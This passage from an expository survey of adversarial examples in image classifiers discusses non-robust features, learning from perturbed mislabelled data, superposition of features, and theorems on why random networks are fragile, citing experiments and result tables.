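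E[ minimum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · g(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

which means that it still points to the correct category, on average, after the worst perturbation within the budget. A useful, non-robust feature has a positive first average and a negative second one. It predicts the label on natural images, but an attacker can make it predict the wrong one.

If a feature is a weighted sum of pixel values, the worst ℓ∞ perturbation shifts it by the same sum as in the linear explanation. Ignoring the limits on valid pixel values, the second average is then

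ρ − ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

where ρ is now the feature's exact usefulness on unaltered images. It can't exceed 1, and weights of size 0.01 were already enough to shift the score of a CIFAR-10 image by nearly that much, so almost any linear feature with weights that large is non-robust at the usual budget. Because each feature must have a variance of 1, one that responds to a pattern that hardly varies between images needs large weights.

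### A thousand weak clues

A year earlier, *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) described artificial data in which the most accurate classifier has to use such features. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label y with a probability of, say, 95%, and d weak features, each following a bell curve with mean ηy and variance 1.

With d = 1,000 and η = 2/√1,000, or about 0.063, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 52.5% of the time. The average of all 1,000 features has the same mean, but its standard deviation is only 1/√1,000, or about 0.032. Its mean is therefore two standard deviations from zero, and it has the correct sign about 98% of the time. Suppose an attacker shifts every weak feature by 2η, or 0.126, towards the wrong category. This shift is only about an eighth of one feature's standard deviation, but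 it moves the mean of the average from 0.063 to −0.063, and accuracy falls to about 2%.

A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack, because a shift of 0.126 can't turn 1 into −1. Combining the strong feature with the weak ones gives an accuracy of about 99%, but Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier this accurate can be robust. On 5% of inputs, the strong feature points to the wrong category and the weak ones usually point to the right one. A classifier that errs on only 1% of all inputs must be right about at least four-fifths of this group. The attack makes the weak features contradict the strong one on the other 95% of inputs as well, and nothing in the numbers reveals that the strong feature is now the correct one. The classifier therefore gets at least four-fifths of these wrong, and its robust accuracy is at most a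 fifth of 95%, or 19%. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability p and the classifier's ordinary error rate is τ, robust accuracy is at most

τ · p / (1 − p)

More training data can't raise this limit. Stutz and colleagues' results with letters suggested that enough data would close the gap, but Tsipras and colleagues found the opposite tendency on real images. Adversarial training improved accuracy on unaltered digits when there were few training images, but reduced it when there were enough of them.

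The limit matters only if p is clearly below 1. For p = 0.999, it places no restriction on a classifier with 99% accuracy. People label most photographs by what they can see, so the visible features should determine the label almost completely. Tsipras and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier may exist for such data, but they argue that current models may still depend on non-robust features and will lose some accuracy without them. The trade-off would then reflect how well networks can learn the visible features, which could improve.

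### Training on robust features only

To test their account on photographs, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from a training set. They started with an adversarially trained network, which should respond mainly to robust features. For each training image, they picked a second image at random and altered it by gradient descent until it produced nearly the same activations in the network's second-to-last layer as the first image. They gave the altered image the first image's label. Any other features in it came from the randomly chosen image, so they should not predict the label.

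Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way, and it resisted attacks on normal test images. When they built the images with an ordinary network instead, the new network was accurate but fragile. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10, with ℓ∞ attacks:

| Training | Accuracy, unaltered images | Robust accuracy at 3/255 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
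|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |
| Ordinary training, "robust" images | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| Ordinary training, "non-robust" images | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% |

Changing the data alone raised robust accuracy from 3.7% to 42.2% at the smaller budget, but had almost no benefit at the usual budget. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also found little robustness with AutoAttack, and called the original result a false sense of robustness.

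Crawford and colleagues traced the shortfall to the new network, which had again learned non-robust features. When they used this network to build another set of images by the same method, the results looked like the randomly chosen starting images, as they do with an ordinary network. The training images therefore influence robustness, but they don't fully determine which features a network learns.

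### Learning from labels that look wrong

In the second and better-known experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it a chosen wrong label, then stored the image under that label. To a person, practically every label in the resulting training set is wrong. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

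| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet with fewer categories |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, wrong labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, each category relabelled as one other category | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10%. The last row is the strictest test. If every training picture of a cat has the label "deer", a network that learns what cats look like will label the cats in the test set as deer. It can label any of them correctly only if it learned "cat" from the perturbations added to pictures of something else.

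Robust features explain part of the accuracy with random labels. A small perturbation can slightly strengthen a robust feature, and since the robust features no longer predict the labels, a network can learn from this faint signal. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested for this leakage with a linear classifier limited to ten provably robust features. It reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set when trained on the random labels, but only 6.8%, worse than guessing, when trained on the systematic ones. Leakage therefore explains some of the 63.3% accuracy with random labels and apparently none of the 43.7% with systematic labels.

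Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are unperturbed. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, and ran it on the CIFAR-10 training set. A second network, trained only on the 18,768 images the first had mislabeled, with the incorrect labels kept, reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. In Wallace's view, both experiments are forms of distillation, in which one network learns from another's answers. The wrong labels contain information about the first network, and the second uses that information to partly reconstruct the first.

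Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that they do claim this kind of distillation happens. Their result holds even when the two networks have different designs, so the first network must be passing on features rather than a set of weights. The second network could not become accurate if those features were useless on natural images.

If two networks use the same predictive patterns, a perturbation that reverses those patterns should fool both. Ilyas and colleagues built the systematically mislabelled set with a ResNet-50 and trained five other designs on it. The designs that learned most from it were also the ones that the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often.

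### Adversarial examples with nothing to learn from

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) constructs adversarial examples that lack usable features. The attack searches for a change that fools the target network but not ten others, by lowering the target's loss on the wrong label and the others' loss on the correct label.

At a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, this attack fooled its target 98.6% of the time, almost as often as projected gradient descent. But it transferred to a newly trained network in only 0.8% of cases, compared with 52.1% for projected gradient descent. Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with labels systematically shifted to the wrong class. A network trained on the ordinary adversarial examples classified 23.7% of unaltered test images correctly. A network trained on examples from the new attack classified only 2.5% correctly, and 75.9% of its answers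 matched the shifted labels, as we would expect if it had learned only from what people can see.

Nakkiran also showed that fragility can arise when the data contain no vulnerable direction. In the task, images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% have the wrong label. On a scale where black is −1 and white is 1, a simple linear classifier resists changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A network trained until it fitted nearly all of 10,000 images, including the mislabelled ones, gave a different answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust. Tanay and Griffin had found a similar result with a linear classifier that fitted noise images.

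Nakkiran's last objection is that the definition of a non-robust feature is empty. A feature's usefulness depends only on its values for natural images, so it can take any values on other images and remain just as useful. Every robust feature therefore has a non-robust counterpart with the same values on all natural images. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) makes the related point that adding a fragile, useless feature to a robust, useful one produces a feature that counts as both useful and non-robust.

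Engstrom and colleagues concede that their definitions are too loose, but argue that the experiment rules out such cases. An attack on Goh's mixture would reverse only the useless part, leaving the robust part paired with the wrong label, so a network trained on those images would fail on the test set. They also say their claim allows for adversarial examples that are bugs, meaning flaws of a particular network, but that fixing such flaws won't be enough as long as the data also contain useful, non-robust features. Nakkiran's examples even strengthen the proposed link with transfer, since a new network learns nothing from the perturbations that do not transfer.

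This answer is convincing, but it makes the account less sweeping than the title *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* suggests. The experiments show that standard attacks often reverse predictive patterns, but not that removing those patterns would make a network robust. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) instead attributes the fragility to features that are represented in overlapping directions inside the network.

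### How a perturbation can contain a category

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that learning from perturbations works in a simple case. They consider a network with one hidden layer and two categories, and training images that are nearly at right angles to one another. Earlier work had shown that, after long training, such a network classifies a new image z by the sign of

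b(z) = Σ λₙ yₙ (xₙ · z)

where xₙ and yₙ are the training images and labels, and the λₙ are positive weights. The boundary is therefore flat, and the best perturbation towards a label t is ε · t · u, where u is the sum of all λₙyₙxₙ scaled to length 1. If the categories are cats and dogs, this perturbation is a faint overlay of all the training cats minus all the training dogs. It looks like noise because so many pictures overlap.

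Now train a second network on the perturbed images xₙ + ε · tₙ · u with the labels tₙ. Substituting these into the formula, and using the fact that tₙ² = 1, gives

b′(z) = Σ μₙ tₙ (xₙ · z) + ε (u · z) Σ μₙ

where the μₙ are again positive. The first sum comes from the mislabelled images. If the labels are random, its terms have random signs and mostly cancel. The second part always has the same sign as b(z), because u points in the direction that the first network uses. With enough images, the second part determines the answer for most inputs, and the two networks agree.

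A network can learn from perturbations even without natural images. Kumano and colleagues added perturbations to random noise and trained a network on the result. The network then classified 28 to 33% of MNIST digits correctly, depending on the perturbation norm, although it had not been trained on any images of digits. The same procedure failed on CIFAR-10, where accuracy stayed near 10%.

The proof requires much smaller perturbations than researchers use in practice. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) later removed the restriction to nearly perpendicular images for wide two-layer networks. Neither version of the theory shows whether the features are robust. In the simple case, the perturbations transmit whatever boundary the first network has, as Wallace's distillation would also predict. That boundary is flat and depends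 on all the training images, so individual networks have little room for the quirks that Nakkiran exploited.

### How often attacks use predictive patterns

Crawford and colleagues measured how often ordinary attacks depend on such quirks. For each network they attacked, they trained four more copies from different random starting weights. They measured how much the perturbation changed the copies' average output, then divided this by the typical difference in output between natural images from the two categories. A score near 1 means the copies respond as if the image had really changed category. A score near 0 means only the attacked network has changed its answer, which Crawford and colleagues call an "adversarial bug".

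The table gives their results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, counting scores below 0.10 as bugs. The shares refer only to attacks that succeeded.

| Budget (ℓ∞) | Ordinary network: robust accuracy | Ordinary network: share of bugs | Adversarially trained: robust accuracy | Adversarially trained: share of bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | – | – |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | – | – |
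| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 1.4% | 3.5% |

Nearly all successful attacks on the ordinary network change features that the copies share when the budget is the usual 8/255, but most do not at the smallest budget. Ilyas and colleagues' account therefore works least well for the smallest changes, which are the hardest for people to notice. The exact share depends on the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.01, bugs make up only 23.1% of the successful attacks at 1/255.

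Bugs are also less stable than ordinary adversarial examples. Crawford and colleagues used Nakkiran's method to produce perturbed images that did not transfer, then applied the same kinds of slight crops, rotations and colour changes used in training. The network then labelled about 86% of the images correctly. About 95% of ordinary adversarial examples made with the same perturbation budget of 16/255 kept their wrong label.

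Training methods affect the two weaknesses differently. Sharpness-aware minimization trains a network so that small changes to its weights don't raise the loss much. It reduced the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%, but the average change needed to alter the shared features stayed at 0.013, or about 3/255. In an adversarially trained network, that change was about four times as large.

Copies with the same design and training method may share flaws unrelated to useful patterns in the data, and the measure counts these flaws as features. The proportion of attacks that reverse predictive patterns could therefore be lower than the table suggests.

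### A correct boundary that people would not draw

If non-robust features predict the label, the learned boundary can be far from the one people would draw and still classify natural images correctly. In the usual version of the mismatch explanation, by contrast, the learned boundary is a poor approximation of the true one.

In a variation on the tilted boundary example, people use only the first coordinate, which has means of 1 and −1 in the two categories and a standard deviation of 0.5. The second has means of 0.05 and −0.05, a difference too small for people to see, but its standard deviation is only 0.02. If the coordinates vary independently and follow bell curves, a vertical boundary, which uses only the first coordinate, has an error rate of 2.3%. The most accurate boundary gives the second coordinate about 31 times as much weight as the first. It is tilted by about 88 degrees and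 lies only 0.08 from each category's centre, but its error rate is 0.07%. Tanay and Griffin attributed the harmful tilt to overfitting, which more data should reduce, but in this example more data would help a model learn the tilt more precisely.

Ilyas and colleagues describe the general case as a mismatch between two measures of distance. The attacker's limit on the size of a change is the same in every direction, whereas the most accurate classifier measures a change relative to the natural variation in that direction. In their model, which also uses two bell-shaped categories, adversarial training makes the classifier's measure more like the attacker's, so the classifier gives less weight to directions in which the data vary little. They conclude that adversarial examples are a "human" phenomenon, because people decide which small changes shouldn't matter.

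This also clarifies Suggala and colleagues' proof that accuracy and robustness are compatible. The proof assumes that no labelling is more accurate than h, the intended one. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the most accurate labelling uses the weak features, so the attack changes its answer too. If h is that labelling, the altered input is not an adversarial example by Suggala and colleagues' definition. Accuracy and robustness conflict only if h is the labelling of someone who ignores the weak features. People do ignore them in photographs, and the altered picture of a cat still shows a cat. The model's answer is wrong, even if the pattern it used reliably predicts the labels of natural photographs.

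*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, a philosophical paper from 2020, therefore argues that we can't dismiss these features as overfitting, and that people may miss them because our eyes aren't sharp enough or we can't take in fine patterns spread across a whole image. Li and colleagues disagree that these patterns are real features. They trained networks on "non-robust" images in several ways, then tested how well a linear classifier could use what the networks had learned. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, ordinary training with labels reached 64.5% of the accuracy it achieved on natural images. Training to match altered copies of the same picture reached only 7.4%, and training to remove noise reached 14.1%. With "robust" images, all three figures were above 77%. These results don't refute Ilyas and colleagues, because a pattern can predict a label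 without helping to remove noise from a picture, but they suggest that the patterns contain little information beyond the label.

Non-robust features can also mislead a network when nobody attacks it. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on unaltered ImageNet photographs. On 10% of the photographs, the ordinary network was right and the adversarially trained one was wrong. The reverse was true on 4.3%. When the researchers removed the finest detail from the photographs in that 4.3%, the ordinary network classified 31.8% of them correctly. Non-robust features probably don't explain the whole 4.3%, because any two networks disagree about some images.

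The learned boundary is also correct only for images like those in the training data. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with random wrong labels on five collections of medical images. On tissue slides, the resulting network reached 59.2% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing, though some of this may be leakage of the kind Goh found. A network trained normally on the slides scored 88.6%, and an adversarially trained one 76.1%. After blurring, compression and other changes to the test images, the normal network fell to 24.9% and the adversarially trained one to 45.8%.

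## Features packed into too few dimensions

Ilyas and colleagues' account concerns patterns in the data, but the way a network stores the patterns it learns could also be a weakness. Each layer of a network outputs a fixed number of values, called dimensions. If the network has to represent more features than a layer has dimensions, the features must share dimensions. Researchers call this superposition, and attackers may be able to exploit it.

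### Overlapping directions

Researchers who study the inner workings of networks often assume that a layer represents each feature as a direction. If feature i has the value aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1, the layer's output is

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

A later layer can read feature j by measuring how far h extends along vⱼ. The result is

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the other features. The product vᵢ · vⱼ is the overlap between two directions, which is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are the same. A layer with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, so if it stores more than d features, some of them must overlap. Reading one feature then gives its own value plus the sum of the others' values times their overlaps with it. This extra sum is the interference.

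Interference does little harm if most features are absent from most inputs. In the simplest case, a single number stores two features, one pushing it up and the other pushing it down. If they rarely occur together, a positive number indicates the first and a negative number the second, and a rectified linear unit can read either one. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that this recovery becomes nearly perfect as the features become rarer, whereas a linear readout always misses at least half of each feature's variation. With many features, a network can also subtract a small fixed amount from each readout, so that the rectified linear unit turns weak interference into zero.

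### What an attacker gains

Suppose a target feature overlaps each of 100 other features by 0.1. If a natural image contains three of the others, each with a value of 1, the interference is only 0.3. Now let an attacker raise all 101 features by 0.1. The readout of the target rises by

0.1 + 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.1

Without overlap, it would rise by 0.1. As in the linear explanation, many tiny changes add up because they have effects in the same direction.

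The elevenfold gain depends on a limit that applies to each feature separately, as an ℓ∞ budget does. Together, the 101 changes have an ℓ2 length of about 1. With an ℓ2 budget of 1 and no overlaps, the best attack would use the whole budget on the target and raise the readout by 1. With the overlaps, it spreads the budget across all the features and raises the readout by √(1² + 100 × 0.1²), or about 1.4. The overlaps help much less under an ℓ2 budget because changing more features leaves less of the budget for each one.

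More crowding increases this gain only slowly. If n features share d dimensions, the squared gain must average at least n/d, so 100 features in 20 dimensions give a typical gain of at least √5, or about 2.2. If the budget limited the change to the layer's output h instead of the features, overlap would give no gain, because no readout can change by more than the length of the step in h.

The overlaps also tilt the boundary. The readout gives the target feature a weight of 1, and the overlaps raise the weight of each other feature from 0 to 0.1, which turns the boundary by 45 degrees. The tilt is towards features that are rarely present, so it causes few errors on natural images, much like the tilt along low-variance directions that Tanay and Griffin described.

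### A hundred features in twenty dimensions

Elhage and colleagues tested the connection between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in 2022, using toy models whose features they knew. Shi and colleagues report that Elhage's team used the models' weights to calculate perturbations a tenth as long as the average input, and that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) extended this work with a small network that receives 100 feature values, x, compresses them into 20 numbers and tries to reproduce the original list:

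h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU is the rectified linear unit. The columns of W are the feature directions, so researchers can measure every overlap. They can control superposition by changing how often features occur. The network stores few features when all of them are always present, because interference then adds a lot of error, and it stores more when features are rare. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 models, lowering the chance that a feature is present from 100% to 10% across them, and attacked each model with one gradient step a tenth as long as the average input.

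Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Gorton and Lewis leave the dip as an open question, but one possible reason is that increasing one feature in a pair only lowers the other's readout, so it can't make an absent feature appear present. The experiment changes the data as well as the amount of superposition, but Gorton and Lewis argue that rarer features should by themselves make a model harder to attack, which would hide part of superposition's effect.

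They also tested the effect in the other direction by training new models on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial inputs. These models became more robust and stored fewer features per dimension. In one comparison, an ordinary model had twice the average overlap of a robust one. The robust models resisted attacks better than expected from their amount of superposition, so the arrangement of the directions probably matters as well as their number.

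Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, used the same toy model to study why adversarial training has this effect. Elimadi multiplied 30 of the 100 features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2 to imitate robust and non-robust features. At all four levels of sparsity, the adversarially trained models dropped the 70 small features and kept the other 30, whereas ordinary models kept all 100 at two of those levels. On this account, adversarial training discards non-robust features, so the remaining ones don't have to overlap as much.

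But the experiment's design makes this result likely. The attack budget was more than four times the largest value a small feature could take, so an attacker could always overwhelm these features, no matter how the network stored them. They also contributed very little to the training loss. The experiment therefore shows how dropping fragile features can reduce superposition, but it doesn't show that reducing superposition makes the remaining features robust.

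### Indirect evidence from image networks

Nobody has a list of the features in a real image network, so researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder. This second network learns a large set of directions and rebuilds a layer's output from only a few of them at a time. Gorton and Lewis fitted autoencoders to four stages of ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, some normally and some adversarially at ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. With the same number of directions allowed per input, the autoencoders rebuilt the outputs of the more robust networks more accurately.

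Gorton and Lewis infer that the robust networks have less superposition, and say they can't think of another explanation. But adversarially trained networks also discard some of the information in an image, which could make their outputs easier to rebuild whether or not the directions overlap. Shi and colleagues consider the evidence for a link to interference limited, because the study did not test for such confounding factors.

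Adversarial images also activated more of the autoencoders' directions. In the last stage, the average number of active directions rose from 126 for unaltered images to 351 after projected gradient descent, but only to 128 after the one-step fast gradient sign method. An attack that exploits many overlaps should increase the number, but an autoencoder trained on ordinary images might also use more directions to describe any unfamiliar output.

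A different measure gives a less consistent result. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, counted "effective features" from the share of an autoencoder's total activity that each direction receives. If pᵢ is that share, the count is

F = exp( −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ )

The count, F, is 10 when ten directions are equally active and approaches 1 when a single direction dominates. Adversarial training did not always lower F, as it should if it worked by removing superposition. In small networks, F fell by up to 60% on tasks with ten categories but rose to as much as double on tasks with two. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the late ones. When the researchers made this network a quarter as wide, the rise in the late layers disappeared.

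Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks, while one without it has to drop some. Their count depends on the quality of the autoencoder, and they recommend it only for comparing networks. It also doesn't measure how much the directions overlap, so a network could have more features but arrange them in a way that leaves it less vulnerable. Even so, the results rule out the prediction that a more robust network always represents fewer features.

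### Predicting the attack from the overlaps

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem of unknown features by studying a network's last step. The score for each category c is w_c · h, where h is the vector of values entering that step and w_c is a known direction. There are often more of these directions than dimensions. For example, ResNet-18 calculates 1,000 ImageNet scores from 512 values.

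Suppose that h is a linear function of the input, h = Ex. Changing the input by δ raises the score of category k relative to category j by (w_k − w_j) · Eδ. For an ℓ2 budget of ε, the best perturbation is therefore

δ = ε Eᵀ(w_k − w_j) / ‖Eᵀ(w_k − w_j)‖

The attacker finds the direction in the layer that separates the two scores, then maps it back to a change in the input.

The overlaps between category directions determine which parts of the input the attack changes. Suppose the network represents the evidence for each category along that category's direction, with w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0, 1) and w₃ = (1, 1)/√2. The overlap of w₃ with w₂ − w₁ is zero, so an attack that turns category 1 into category 2 does not change the evidence for category 3. If w₃ is (1, −1)/√2 instead, the overlap is −√2, and the attack strongly reduces the evidence for category 3, even though it is neither the original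 category nor the target.

Stevinson and colleagues tested the formula on an artificial task in which each input contains several numbers for each category, and the correct category is the one with the largest total, so they could recompute the correct label after every attack. The networks had to compress the evidence into fewer dimensions than there were categories. Perturbations found by projected gradient descent matched the formula closely, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 categories in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10 and 0.92 for 90 in 30. Random directions had a cosine similarity of about zero.

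This match is weaker evidence for superposition than it may seem. In a linear network, the formula is the gradient of the difference between the two scores, so an attack that follows gradients should come close to it whether or not features overlap. Shi and colleagues also point out that the formula alone doesn't show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

The experiments that changed the amount of overlap are more informative. When a network had as many dimensions as categories, it learned directions at right angles to each other, and 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples, because every change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct answer. With two dimensions and changes limited to a size of 0.2, robust accuracy fell from 98.7% for two categories to 75.8% for four, 31.0% for six and 11.1% for eight. Adding categories also makes the task harder, but in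 another experiment the researchers forced one category's direction to stay at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the other categories then left that category's part of the input unchanged.

The same setting could also explain why attacks transfer between networks. If two networks' arrangements of directions differ only by a rotation, their overlaps are the same, and so are their best perturbations. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks with seven categories and two dimensions from different random starting weights, and varied how often evidence for different categories appeared together. When the evidence for each category appeared independently, the networks arranged their directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the categories formed pairs that appeared together, 33% transferred. When neighbouring categories in a fixed circular order tended to appear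 together, the arrangements became nearly identical, and 98% transferred. This accounts for partial transfer better than explanations that predict shared directions but not how similar they should be.

### Vision transformers with a narrow last layer

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on photographs, with a narrow layer just before the category scores. For each successful attack, they measured how much the perturbation changed each category's score and compared these changes with the overlaps at the last step. They left out the original and target categories, which would have inflated the correlation. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, averaged over five networks for each width.

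| Width of the narrow layer | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between attack and overlaps | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Accuracy, unaltered images | 57.6% | 78.2% | 87.5% | 89.1% |
| Accuracy, images with blur, noise and similar damage | 50.2% | 66.5% | 74.8% | 77.2% |
| Robust accuracy | 11.5% | 12.9% | 13.4% | 13.8% |

The correlations follow the predicted trend, and the researchers found the same trend with two other network designs. Part of this trend is automatic, because all ten scores are weighted sums of the same few numbers. With only two numbers, the scores can't all vary independently.

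The effect also appears in networks without a deliberately narrow layer. When Stevinson and colleagues trained such networks with more weight decay, which penalises large weights, the number of dimensions accounting for 95% of the variation in the layer's output fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

The robust accuracies fit less well with superposition as the main cause. Stevinson and colleagues emphasise that accuracy on damaged images follows ordinary accuracy while robust accuracy stays low, so limited capacity alone doesn't explain adversarial fragility. But at a width of 10, each category could have its own dimension, and the average overlap was only 0.12, compared with 0.61 at a width of 2. The wider networks were still about as fragile, resisting the attack on roughly 15% of the images they normally got right, compared with roughly 20% for the narrowest networks.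 Overlap between the category directions influences which perturbations work, but removing most of it did not make these networks robust. Features in earlier layers may still overlap, or the fragility may have another cause.

### The main cause or one of several

Gorton and Lewis take seriously the possibility that superposition is the primary cause of adversarial examples, and write that in theory it seems enough to explain every adversarial phenomenon they know of. On this account, perturbations look like noise because they combine many unrelated features, and adversarial training lowers accuracy because a network with less superposition has room for fewer features. The relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues also fits if the perturbations contain overlapping combinations of useful features. But the other explanations account for many of these observations too, so the fit doesn't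 strongly favour superposition.

The explanation must also account for perturbations much smaller than those in the toy attacks. The toy perturbations were a tenth as long as the input, whereas the usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is about 2% of the length of an image of medium brightness. Under an ℓ2 budget, one layer's overlaps give only a modest gain. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the effect compounds from layer to layer. A gain of √5 per layer would reach 3,125 over ten layers, but only if one perturbation were the worst possible for every layer at once.

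Stevinson and colleagues make the weaker claim that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability. Their artificial networks are evidence that it is sufficient, and the linear classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues trained to separate 3s from 7s is evidence that it isn't necessary. That classifier calculates a single score directly from the pixels, so it has no layer in which features could be packed into too few dimensions, yet attacks on it almost always succeed. Superposition could still be the main cause in deep networks, but it can't be the cause of every adversarial example.

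To find out how much superposition matters for robustness in deep networks, researchers would have to reduce the overlap between features in an ordinary image network while keeping its features, accuracy and size the same, then measure robustness. Gorton and Lewis had no method for controlling superposition in real networks, so they could test only the reverse, whether robustness affects superposition. Sparse autoencoders estimate a network's features but don't change how much they overlap.

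Another obstacle is that a layer of fixed width can't store more features than dimensions without overlap. Removing all the overlap means either widening the layer, which gives the network more capacity, or dropping features. A network that drops its non-robust features, as Elimadi's toy models did, could become more robust for the reason Ilyas and colleagues gave, even if the overlap had never affected its robustness.

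## Why training produces fragile boundaries

The explanations based on tilted boundaries, shallow dimples and overlapping features all describe networks after training. Some tasks on which networks are fragile also have a robust solution, so we still need to know why training doesn't find it. The cause could be the network's random initial weights, the way gradient descent changes them, the training examples and their labels, or the number of weights. Researchers have proved theorems about each of these, mostly for networks far simpler than the ones that classify photographs.

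### Before training

An untrained network has random weights and gives arbitrary answers, but we can still ask how far an input is from the nearest point where the answer changes. Take a classifier that answers with the sign of w·x, where the weights w are random. In d dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given input, so w·x typically has a size of only ‖w‖‖x‖/√d. The distance from x to the boundary is |w·x|/‖w‖, or about

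‖x‖/√d

For a CIFAR-10 image, this distance is 1.8% of the image's length. An image of medium brightness has a length of about 28, so the boundary is about 0.5 away, the same as the usual ℓ2 budget. For an ImageNet photograph, the distance is 0.26% of the length.

*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ2 Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proved that random networks of rectified linear units behave the same way, up to logarithmic factors, if each layer is much narrower than the one before. An attacker can find the perturbation by following the gradient in very small steps.

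One large step is enough in a random network with two layers, as Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*. Their network has k neurons and computes

f(x) = (1/√k) · Σ aᵢ ψ(wᵢ · x)

where ψ is the activation function, each wᵢ is a random vector with a length of about 1, and each aᵢ is 1 or −1 at random. Inputs have length √d. The k terms of the sum have random signs and mostly cancel, so the sum is about √k in size and the score f(x) is about 1. By a similar calculation, the gradient's length is also roughly constant, whatever the values of k and d.

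The remaining step is to show that the gradient hardly changes near x. A perturbation δ shifts each neuron's input by only about ‖δ‖/√d, so if δ is much shorter than √d, few neurons switch on or off and the network is nearly linear. A step of constant length along the gradient therefore changes the score by a constant amount, which is enough to reverse its sign. The ratio of that step's length to the input's is on the order of 1/√d. For networks with random weights, this argument is close to a proof of the linear explanation that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed.

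When Bubeck and colleagues simulated such networks with more than 50 neurons and 50 input dimensions, a step along the gradient reversed the answer for all 10,000 inputs. The step also reversed every answer in networks with up to six hidden layers, though these had to be larger.

In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021), Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri extended the proof to networks with any fixed number of layers, with only mild limits on their widths. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) later removed the limits on width. But Bartlett and colleagues also proved that a random network with enough layers gives almost the same output for every input, so no small change can reverse its answer.

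Image networks are usually convolutional, meaning they apply the same weights at every position in the image. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proved that one gradient step with a length of order ‖x‖/√d also reverses the answer of a random convolutional network, with at least 95% probability. A 2025 theorem guaranteed only longer perturbations and gave no method for finding them. The new proof requires a fixed number of layers that don't widen much and a smooth activation function, which excludes the ordinary rectified linear unit.

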